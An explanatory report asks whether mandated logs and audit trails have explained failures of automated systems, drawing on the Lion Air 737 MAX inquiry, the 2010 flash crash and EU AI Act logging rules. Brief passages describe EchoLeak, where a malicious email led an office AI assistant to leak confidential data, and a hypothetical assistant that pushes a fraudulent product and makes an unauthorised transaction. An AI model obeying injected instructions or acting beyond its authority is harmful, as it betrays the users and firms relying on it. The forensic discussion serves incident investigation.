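# Has mandatory algorithmic record-keeping ever produced usable safety evidence?

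## What are these records, and what would make them usable safety evidence?

Under mandatory algorithmic record-keeping, a law, regulation or binding standard requires the makers or operators of an automated system to record and keep data about what the system does. Aviation, road vehicles and share trading all have such requirements. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence (AI), extends them to AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Data captured under these requirements is a mandated record, while data a firm captures for its own reasons is a voluntary record, even if the firm later gives it to investigators.

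The argument for requiring these records is that when a system fails, they will let people find out what went wrong and keep it from happening again. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share markets, made this case when it ordered a market-wide trading record. According to *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the SEC document adopting the rule, regulators and the public would get a prompt account of "what happened, and possibly why". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) caution in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting information about AI incidents does not by itself produce learning or lower risk. Someone still has to obtain the record, trust it and find in it a reason to change the system.

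### Logs, incident reports and documentation

Laws tend to lump together several kinds of record that have little in common. A log is a time-ordered file of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. An audit trail links log entries so that an outsider can follow one item, such as a share order, from start to finish. An incident report is an account that a firm must send to an authority after a harmful event. Design documentation describes what the developers intended the system to do and how they built and tested it.

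Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish between records from a system, which describe how it ran, and records about a system, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. Logs belong to the first group and design documentation to the second. Incident reports fit neither well, because a person writes them once the harm is known and decides what to include.

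The preamble to the AI Act blurs different kinds of record. Recital 71, reprinted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), moves within one paragraph from test results and risk-management files to automatic event logs, as if all of them served traceability in the same way. The binding articles separate them. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) explains that Article 11 covers technical documentation and Article 12 covers logs. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that firms must keep the documentation for ten years but the logs for at least six months. An investigator who arrives a year after a failure could therefore find a full description of the design and no log of the event.

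Incident reports have a different weakness because the law requires them only above a certain threshold. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already occurred, so it does not require reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues also find that designers disagree about what the reports are for. Some want enough detail to explain the cause, while others want only a signal that someone should investigate.

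### Who holds the data

The firm that runs a system usually holds its log, and it also has the most to lose if the log exposes a fault. A regulator gets data only where a rule requires firms to submit it or provide it on request, so the rule's wording limits what the regulator can find. Independent investigators, such as academics or outside response teams, usually start with only public information and can check other people's conclusions only as far as those who hold the data allow.

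*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The advice firm can match its logs against the instructions and documents that the assistant received, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from a substitute model or from probing, so its conclusion is much less certain. The case doesn't show how often real inquiries run into this problem, but it does show that whether a record explains a failure can depend on who is investigating.

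### Four qualities of a good record

In the 2012 release, the SEC named four qualities that market data's usefulness depends on. It wrote them for share trading, but none of them is specific to shares.

| Quality | What the SEC asked | A failing the SEC described in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is the data on a given order or trade right? | One broker reports sending an order to another, the other reports no such order, and neither corrects the mismatch. |
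| Completeness | Does the data cover all the activity of interest, in enough detail? | "Blue sheets", the trading records that brokers supply on request, give the date of a trade but not the time, and omit orders that never became trades. |
| Accessibility | Can every regulator who needs the data get it and combine it with other data? | Each exchange has direct access only to its own audit trail, and formats differ from one exchange to the next. |
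| Timeliness | When does the data arrive, and how long must staff work on it before they can use it? | A request for order data from several exchanges can take days or weeks to answer. |

Improving one of these qualities can make another worse. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, ran more than 152 checks on every order event in its audit trail and rejected almost 425,000 reports a day on average. The checks made the data more accurate, but they and the corrections took time, and FINRA typically could not start looking for misconduct across firms until five business days after the data came in.

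Whether a log is complete depends on the question it has to answer. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives an example with two AI agents in one company. One agent may read confidential papers about a pending deal, and the other may send messages to the company's traders. A log can list every read and every message, with cryptographic proof that nobody has altered it, and still leave open whether information from the papers reached the traders. To answer that question, the log would need to mark which data was confidential and link each message to the material it drew on. Janssen's argument is a matter of logic and holds for the cases described. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts with ordinary logs do worse on such questions, but has not yet reported results.

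### Three levels of use

A record is usable safety evidence if someone other than its keeper could obtain it, trust it and use it for at least one of three purposes. The first is reconstruction, which means establishing what happened and in what order. The second is causal explanation, which means establishing why it happened, well enough to say what would have prevented it. The third is safety action, which means a recall, repair, rule or design change that follows from the evidence.

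A record that is good enough to reconstruct events may not reach the next level, which is explaining them. Suppose an automated crane in a warehouse drops a pallet. Its log, correct to the millisecond, lists a fall in clamp pressure, an alarm, a command to open the clamp, and the drop. The log gives the order of events but not why the controller opened the clamp. The pressure sensor may have been faulty, a software update that morning may have changed the alarm threshold, or the designers may have programmed the crane to release its load whenever pressure fell, assuming the load would be close to the floor. Each cause calls for a different repair. To find out which it was, an investigator needs the update history and the design documentation, or a chance to rerun the controller on the same inputs with the old threshold.

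Something similar happened with EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email could make the assistant give away confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that the public notices described what happened but left out the details needed to explain why the assistant complied, so the paper could offer only possible causes. Going further would have required the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the history of changes to its defences, none of which was public.

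Mahale draws the line between ordering and explaining more exactly, for AI agents that complete a task through a sequence of model calls and tool uses. At the lower level an investigator can recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order. At the higher level the investigator can run one step again with a different action while everything else about the original run, including its random draws, stays fixed. The proof that this matters uses an artificial chain of four steps:

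- Steps 1 and 3 are coin flips, 0 or 1, that affect nothing.
- Step 2 is a coin flip that supplies half of the outcome.
- Step 4 copies step 2 nine times in ten, reverses it otherwise, and supplies the other half.

In the run that Mahale examines, steps 2 and 4 both come out as 1, so the outcome is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Without the original random draws, an investigator can test a step only by flipping its coin again and rerunning all the later steps with new draws. Doing this to step 2 lowers the average outcome to ½, a change of −½. Doing it to step 1, which has no influence on the outcome, also gives −½ because the rerun flips step 2's coin again, so the test can't tell the two steps apart. If the record contains the random draws, the investigator can hold them fixed, which gives the correct scores of 0 for step 1 and −½ for step 2.

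Even this better record can mislead. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses step 2, so the two halves cancel and the decisive step scores exactly zero. The result proves that an ordered log can contain too little information to identify a cause. It does not show how often this happens in practice, because Mahale has not tried the method on a deployed system.

A rule change that follows an incident is weak evidence that a record was useful, because regulators can act before they know the cause. After the crash of 6 May 2010, when broad US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered, the SEC and the exchanges introduced trial trading pauses for individual shares before SEC staff had finished working out what had happened. Showing that the record was useful requires evidence that the change drew on the record's contents.

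### What the mandate adds

A record may reach all three levels and still be weak evidence that the law requiring it made a difference, because the firm might have kept the same data anyway. If so, the law's contribution is limited to what it added, such as an extra field, a longer storage period, a common format or a right of access for outsiders.

The survey by Chappidi and colleagues suggests that this overlap is large. They questioned 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. When asked why it kept records, 74% chose monitoring or improving performance, and 65% chose checking that the system worked correctly or finding faults. Only 16% said that their organisation had to record something it would prefer not to, for legal or contractual reasons for instance. This is the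 survey's closest measure of the effect of outside pressure alone. The respondents came from an online panel, reported on their own employers, and mostly had five years' experience or less. Given these figures, we can't safely assume that a log exists because a law demanded it. But they don't show that the firm would have shared a voluntary log, or that the log would have been good enough, since one that helps engineers tune a product may lack what an accident investigator needs.

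The other comparison is between the mandated record and the rest of the evidence. If witnesses, wreckage, commercial data or a firm's own emails give the same answer as the record, the record has confirmed a finding without producing it. The SEC's account of the May 2010 crash bears on both comparisons. Its staff tried to rebuild the market's order books, the lists of offers to buy and sell, from the existing audit trails but could not do so accurately. They relied instead on order-book data from four exchanges, of a kind that some exchanges already sold. Data that exchanges had commercial reasons to keep therefore filled much of the gap left by the mandated trails. The SEC gave this account while arguing for a new and larger mandate, so it had a reason to emphasize the old trails' defects. It also argued that a single consolidated trail would have given the answer much sooner, and speed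 can justify a mandate even when other evidence would eventually have been enough.

The same caution applies to the successes that agencies announce, because an agency chooses which cases to publish and has a budget and rules to defend. Suppose one agency consults a record in 500 inquiries and the record proves decisive in 20, a success rate of 4%. Another consults a record in 25 inquiries and it also proves decisive in 20, a rate of 80%. Each agency can publish 20 true accounts, and a reader of those accounts cannot tell which agency had the higher success rate.

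Outsiders often cannot correct for this, because they cannot see the data. *Government in the Dark*, a report by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, complains that the SEC justifies new rules with data from the Consolidated Audit Trail, the US database of orders and trades in listed shares and options, while nobody outside the agency can check its studies. SIFMA opposes some of those rules, but its complaint about access does not depend on its motives. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026) opens a review of the effectiveness, regulatory use and cost of these systems and invites public comment. A fairer sample would start from the incidents themselves, including those in which investigators opened the record and learned nothing, and count how many reached each level.

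## Have flight recorders explained failures of automated aircraft systems?

Aviation offers the strongest evidence that mandated records can make automated systems safer. Large airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores readings from the instruments and controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound. Software on these aircraft can move the controls without a command from the pilots, so crash investigators may have to explain the behaviour of a program as well as a crew. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, recorder data pointed to a faulty automatic function within days. Airlines were still flying with that function when a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

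### What the recorder must capture

*Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the rule for US airlines in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists 91 items that a recorder may have to capture, including the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the position of the tail surface that trims the nose up or down, the pilots' own trim inputs, and the modes of the automatic flight controls. Some airliners built before October 1991 need to record only 18 items, while those built after August 2002 need at least 88. New Boeing 737s need all 91, and the three extra items concern the rudder system, which US investigators blamed for two fatal 737 crashes in the 1990s. A fixed list therefore tends to reflect failures that regulators already know about.

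To protect the data, other clauses require airlines to run the recorder from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, keep the latest 25 hours, and hold the documents needed to convert stored values into physical units. The recorder must carry a device that helps searchers find it under water. After a serious accident, the airline must preserve the data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask. *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also required the two recorders to be physically separate and to have more reliable power.

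The FAA proposed adding items to the list, arguing that more data would make investigations more thorough and help the industry spot trends and fix faults before an accident.

The US rule does not bind Lion Air, the Indonesian airline in the first crash, but that aircraft's recorder stored 1,790 parameters, far more than the rule's 91. The two counts are not strictly comparable because one listed item can fill several channels, but the gap suggests that the law did not determine everything the recorder captured. A quick access recorder, a separate unit that airlines use for routine monitoring, also gave Lion Air data going back to the aircraft's delivery. The mandate most clearly added a copy built to survive a crash.

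### Who controls the recorder after a crash

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. Its investigators, rather than the airline or the manufacturer, control the wreckage and the recorders. Other countries with a stake, such as the one where the manufacturer designed the aircraft, can appoint representatives to take part.

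Indonesia's transport safety committee, known as KNKT, led the Lion Air inquiry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) joined because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. Singapore and Australia also sent representatives to assist, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* describes Australia's role. KNKT downloaded the recorder memory at its own facility. Boeing took part in the read-out, so the inquiry could draw on its knowledge of the aircraft while KNKT kept control of the evidence. KNKT states that its reports serve safety alone and do not assign blame or liability.

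### What the Lion Air recorder showed

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea within 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. Searchers recovered the data recorder's memory on 1 November. It held about 69 hours of operation over 19 flights, including the one that crashed.

According to the final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), readings from the left and right angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21° from the take-off run until the recording ended. Just after lift-off, the control column began shaking to warn of a stall. About two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, and the aircraft began to trim its nose down automatically. The preliminary version, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), adds that the automatic trimming stopped when the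 crew extended the flaps and resumed after they retracted them again.

In the remaining six and a half minutes, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up trim inputs from the pilots. For most of the flight, the pilots' corrections brought the trim back above 5 units on the aircraft's scale. In the last minute, their inputs were shorter than the automatic ones, and the trim fell towards zero. The aircraft began its final dive at about 1.5 units.

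The recorder's memory went back 19 flights, so investigators could also date the sensor fault. The 21° difference first appeared on the evening of 28 October, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, after engineers in Denpasar had replaced an angle-of-attack sensor. The recorder data could not show why the replacement gave wrong readings. To investigate, Boeing and the NTSB fitted a deliberately misaligned sensor to another 737 MAX and found that the installation test in the maintenance manual would detect the misalignment. Investigators also examined the records and test equipment of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida firm that had repaired the part.

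Only the recorder data linked the bad sensor reading, the repeated commands and the dive on the flight that crashed. Other evidence could have explained part of the accident. Air traffic control had recorded the crew reporting a flight control problem, and the aircraft's broadcast signals gave its track. The crew of the 28 October flight had survived the same fault, and their captain had noticed the aircraft trimming its nose down.

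### From automatic trim to MCAS

The recorded signal was an automatic nose-down trim command, which showed that the aircraft's own systems were moving the tail but not which program was responsible. The captain of the 28 October flight had reported that the speed trim system, an automatic function that 737 pilots already knew, was "running to the wrong direction".

The function at fault was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added to the MAX to push the nose down at high angles of attack. At Boeing's request, the FAA had let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual. KNKT's preliminary report describes automatic trim in its main text and never mentions MCAS. The final report, published almost a year after the crash, attributes the automatic commands to MCAS.

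To make that connection, investigators had to know how Boeing had designed MCAS. It operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and could activate again after the pilots corrected the trim. The recorded data matched this design. The autopilot never engaged, the nose-down commands came with the flaps retracted, one sensor read far too high, and the commands kept returning after the pilots trimmed up.

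On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about unwanted nose-down trim caused by false angle-of-attack readings, and on 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both organisations told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a tail surface that moves without command, and neither mentioned MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that the FAA removed a reference to MCAS from a draft of the directive. The agency said an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the cues of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so the directive left pilots poorly prepared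 to recognise one. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information.

The FAA had little independent knowledge of the design to compare with the recorder data. Late in certification, it had delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing. Insurance Journal (2020), reporting on a review by the US transport department's inspector general, says that FAA certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, and that some of them had never seen a full picture of it before. According to The Columbian, the FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, and its resulting report concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the information Boeing had supplied. FAA management was still reviewing that report when the second aircraft crashed.

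### Why the evidence did not prevent the second crash

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a risk analysis of the MAX fleet. According to the House committee, the FAA took the emergency directive into account and assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to a false MCAS activation. It predicted that, without a software fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years. Earlier accounts, such as *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (Koenig, 2019), put the number of crashes at 15.

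An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and Boeing was aiming for 12 April. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told committee staff that the agency relied on pilots as part of the system.

Waiting may have looked tolerable because a crash before the fix seemed unlikely. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 387, its size by March 2019, would fly about 225 aircraft-years in the seven months to July, so the chance of a crash before the fix would be roughly 1 in 40. It would be somewhat higher if many of the 4,800 aircraft flew for less than 30 years. But one MAX had already crashed in the type's first 17 months of service, when the fleet was smaller, which should have cast doubt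 on a rate that low.

The estimate depended on how pilots would respond, and there was little evidence about that. The recorder had captured two crews facing the fault. One cut off the electric trim about eight minutes after take-off and landed safely, and the other crashed. Two flights can't establish a failure rate, and neither crew had the directive, but the flights did not support the figure of 1 in 100. Searchers recovered the cockpit voice recorder on 14 January 2019, six weeks after the FAA had finished its analysis. In the published excerpts, the first officer reads the checklist for unreliable airspeed while the automatic trim is pushing the nose down, which helps explain why the crew did not treat the trim as the main problem.

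Boeing also had relevant evidence from a simulator test, which a flight recorder could not have captured. In the 2012 test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the inspector general later criticised the FAA's lack of measurable data on human behaviour and its decade-old guidance on assessing risk after an accident.

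On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Some FAA engineers recommended grounding the MAX because the two accidents looked similar, according to 2LT, but officials held off until 13 March. The FAA acted on satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage, before investigators had downloaded the Ethiopian aircraft's recorders.

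The permanent fix drew more on recorder data. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims so far that pilots cannot override it with the control column. These changes address the disagreeing sensors, repeated commands and extreme trim in the Lion Air data, so the fix meets the test of using the record's contents. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020.

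### Features that made the record work

The same aircraft's maintenance log was a weaker record. After the 28 October flight, the captain logged airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not the automatic trim or the column shaker, which had run throughout the flight. Engineers flushed air-pressure units and cleaned a connector, and the aircraft left again the next morning. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that 31 pages were missing from the October logs. The flight recorder had none of these gaps, and five features account for most of the difference between the two records.

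| Feature | How aviation secures it | Effect in the Lion Air inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of parameters | Regulations name the items, so the crew and the airline do not choose them after a fault. | The data covered the sensors and the trim, although no listed item concerned MCAS. |
| Survival | The recorder has a crash-resistant memory and an underwater locator. | Searchers recovered the flight data in three days. The voice recorder's locator had come off, and that search took 11 weeks. |
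| Outside custody | Annex 13 gives control to the country where the accident happened. | KNKT downloaded the data, with Boeing present. |
| Standing investigator | A permanent agency has the staff and equipment to read recorders. | KNKT published factual findings the month after the crash. |
| Published findings | Investigators issue reports that anyone can read. | The House committee used KNKT's final report in its own inquiry into Boeing and the FAA. |

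The FAA's second purpose for recording more data was to have it read before an accident, but aviation had no equally dependable way to make that happen. When the aircraft landed in Jakarta on 28 October, its recorder already held the 21° sensor disagreement and the repeated nose-down commands. The engineers worked from the captain's log entry and ground tests, and the aircraft took off again about seven and a half hours later.

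## Could regulators explain sudden market crashes from trading records?

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered in about 20 minutes. Regulators had records of millions of trades from that afternoon and published a detailed sequence of events in under five months, but experts were still arguing about the cause in 2016. Thousands of firms trade through programs whose rules they keep secret, and prices move as those programs respond to one another. By contrast, a flight recorder covers one aircraft, and the aircraft's manufacturer can tell investigators how its software works.

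### Orders, order books and algorithms

A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best price available. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits if nobody will trade at that price. These waiting orders make up the exchange's order book.

Suppose a share's order book holds offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 100 at $9.00. A market order to sell 250 shares fills the first two offers and half of the third, so the price falls 10% without any news about the company. If buyers had been waiting to take thousands of shares at $10.00, the same order would not have moved the price. Traders call this capacity to absorb orders depth, or liquidity.

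A trading algorithm is a program that decides the timing, size and price of orders. Some algorithms split a big sale into small orders. High-frequency traders use algorithms to buy and sell within fractions of a second, usually without building up a large holding. They often act as go-betweens, so their waiting orders supply much of the market's depth.

Many accounts of the flash crash centre on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It traded on one exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), while the companies' shares traded on many competing exchanges and private venues.

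### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. This timeline, in New York time, follows the summary of their staffs' findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | Worries about European debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
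| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 of them. The E-mini fell about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, passing many back and forth, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini fell another 1.7%. |
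| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then began to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappeared from some individual shares. A few trades went through at one cent and others at $100,000. |

The one-cent trades came from stub quotes, which are token offers at prices far from the market. Market makers, firms that commit to offering both to buy and to sell, had posted them to meet that obligation. When the real offers to buy disappeared, market orders to sell executed against the stub quotes. That evening the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

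### Rebuilding the market from its records

Market reconstruction means rebuilding the order book moment by moment. Staff collect every order, change, cancellation and trade, convert them to a common format, sort them by time and apply them in sequence. The result should show how much traders were willing to buy or sell, and at what price, at any instant. Small clock errors can put events in the wrong order. If one exchange's clock is a tenth of a second fast, a sale there that started a price fall elsewhere can appear to have happened after the fall.

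Twelve days after the crash, the two staffs published CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). For shares, they were still gathering data from dozens of sources and aligning the clocks. The public trade feed covered every completed trade and the best quotes, but not the waiting orders behind them, which made up most orders on any day. For those, staff needed separate systems:

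- an audit trail dating from 1996 that covered orders in Nasdaq-listed shares;
- a New York Stock Exchange system that could take ten days to answer a request;
- the records of each individual exchange.

These trails identified brokers but not their customers. Blue sheets did identify customers, but each broker used its own names for them. A firm that traded through three brokers could therefore appear as three different customers, and staff had no simple way to track its trades through the afternoon.

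The E-mini record was much better because one exchange had captured the trades in one format, with an account and an operator for each order. CFTC staff quickly identified six accounts that acted as go-betweens and found that their share of trading had fallen from about 50% to 46% by the five-second pause. Nine of the ten most active accounts had both bought and sold. The tenth had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51 p.m., and accounted for about 9% of volume in that time. The CFTC's chairman described this trader to Congress on 11 May, five days after the crash.

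Even the futures record did not reliably link accounts to their owners. The CFTC ordered more than 40 large traders to supply further information and considered rules to add ownership data to the record.

The final findings, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates to 30 September, arrived after almost five months.

### The staff's explanation

The staff concluded that the large sale had set off the crash in a market already under stress. The algorithm was programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even though no new buyers had arrived. The company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes on 6 May. An earlier sale of the same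 size had taken it more than five hours, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

Press reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* printed the company's reply that its sales were only 1% of the day's E-mini volume and that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily. The 1% figure is misleading because it compares a 20-minute sale with the whole day's volume. But Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several traders also doubted the staff's account, and CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

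The staff's figures do not settle the question. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. In the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 in total, while investors increasing theirs bought about 50,000. Subtracting the algorithm's sales would eliminate the shortfall in buying of about 30,000 contracts, but this assumes that everyone else would have traded exactly as they did. Some of the buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen.

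### What the complete futures record could not settle

Andrei Kirilenko, a CFTC economist, and three colleagues studied the E-mini audit trail, which showed who traded and which side initiated each trade. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six types by how they traded. In the next version, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the heavy selling. In the abstract of the published version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) emphasise instead that these traders' pattern of trading as prices fell was unchanged from the previous three days.

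Both statements can be true, because selling soon after buying may do no harm on a calm day and considerable harm when few buyers remain. But the 2011 wording suggests that regulators should restrain high-frequency traders, while the 2017 wording suggests that they should look elsewhere for the source of the shock. Although the audit trail can establish the selling pattern, measuring the harm also requires an estimate of what prices would have done without it.

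In April 2015 the US government proposed another cause when it accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders that the trader plans to cancel. The complaint, CFTC (2015), describes a program that Sarao switched on and off to move E-mini prices. On the 12 days that the CFTC used as examples, he traded an average of $7.8 billion in contracts a day and made about $530,000 a day. A later release, CFTC (2016), describes a court order over spoofing in which the large orders were often modified hundreds of times, to keep them from trading, and then canceled. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but the plea did not settle whether his conduct caused the crash.

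Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the government's claim with data bought from the CME. Earlier academic work had mostly relied on completed trades, but this data held every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the book, to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up far from the current price, as they would if Sarao had been spoofing. But across the range of days they checked, orders that far from the market had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the spoofing probably did not cause the crash and that the large sale, in an unsettled market, was enough to explain it.

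An expert for the CFTC had concluded the opposite, that imbalances deep in the E-mini order book do move prices. Specialists with detailed data on the same market therefore disagreed about whether the alleged mechanism works at all. Aldrich and colleagues averaged their result over many days, and they concede that it cannot rule out programs that watched for deep imbalances on 6 May and withdrew when they saw them.

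Aldrich and colleagues also found a possible rival explanation for the recovery. As prices fell, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, took longer and longer to reach the public feed. When the delay hit 90 seconds, the feed began to label those reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The five-second futures pause had ended shortly before. The labels may have reassured traders that the alarming prices were old, or the delay may have been only a symptom of heavy trading. They treat the idea as tentative because they don't know which feeds the trading programs used.

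The deeper obstacle is that order records don't contain the rules that produced the orders. The staff concluded that Waddell & Reed's algorithm ignored price, but a program with a minimum price just below that day's low would have sent the same orders. An investigator needs the program's settings to tell the two apart. The order books also show that buyers withdrew from many shares, but the staff learned why by interviewing firms. The firms said that automatic limits had paused their systems, that they suspected faulty data, and that they feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

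Regulators therefore cannot apply Mahale's test for explaining an automated decision, rerunning one step while everything else stays fixed, to a whole market. They would need every active program, its settings and the judgments of the people supervising it. A crash that starts with one firm's mistake, such as the Citigroup error that briefly sank European shares in May 2022, is easier to explain because that firm holds much of the evidence.

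### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Regulators had less complete mandated records when prices moved suddenly in two other markets. US government bonds, or Treasuries, trade directly between dealers, trading firms and investors, while Treasury futures trade on the CME. In 2014 no rule required firms to report the direct trades to a central database.

On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year Treasury, the annual return a buyer locks in, moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 below its opening, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The oddest stretch began at 9:33 a.m., when yields plunged and rebounded within 12 minutes. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) reports that yields had swung more in a single day only three times since 1998, each after a major policy announcement.

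Five agencies took nine months to publish a joint report on the October 2014 Treasuries crash. The U.S. Treasury says they used non-public data from the markets for Treasury futures and for Treasuries themselves. The agencies documented a decline in order-book depth and found that high-frequency firms were often on both sides of the same trade, but they did not find a "clear, single cause". Missing data can't fully explain why they didn't find one, because they had detailed futures records. They nevertheless recommended greater access to data, according to WatersTechnology's *US Authorities Release Findings on October '14 Treasuries Crash*. From July 2017, FINRA required its member firms to report their Treasury trades.

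Investigators had fewer records to work with in currency trading. Banks and trading firms exchange pounds for dollars on many private platforms and directly with one another, and no regulator collected all of these trades. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell about 9% against the dollar and quickly recovered much of the loss. Three months later, a committee of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, published its inquiry, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016*. The committee pointed to several factors, including the quiet hour, sales by firms hedging options, and automatic sell orders that took effect as the price dropped, but did not identify one clear trigger. The crash did not lead to a general duty to report immediate currency trades. The FX Global Code, a set of conduct standards published in 2017, is voluntary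 and was already in preparation when sterling fell.

The CFTC could point to one large seller within five days of the 2010 crash, while the inquiries into the 2014 and 2016 events did not publicly single out a trader. Better records may explain the difference, but there may also have been no dominant seller to find in the later events.

### Did the safety measures need the reconstruction?

The preliminary report of 18 May already described plans for the trial pauses in individual shares. On 10 June the SEC approved a five-minute pause for S&P 500 shares that moved 10% within five minutes, and on 10 September it extended the rule to about 1,000 large companies and some funds. When the final report appeared, the agencies' chairs said in a statement that the report reaffirmed the importance of steps they had already taken (SEC, 2010).

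Ordinary trade prices were enough to justify the pauses. They showed that about 86% of securities had stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, while the rest had fallen further and some had traded at a cent. The same prices revealed the problem with stub quotes, which the SEC banned in November 2010.

The safeguards introduced later needed little more than public price data. Since 2013, price bands have prevented shares from trading outside a moving range around their recent price. Regulators also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall in the S&P 500 to a 7% fall. Public prices from the 2010 crash were enough to compare the two thresholds. On 6 May, a fund that tracks the index traded 8.5% below its previous close, so the old threshold would not have stopped trading and the new one probably would have.

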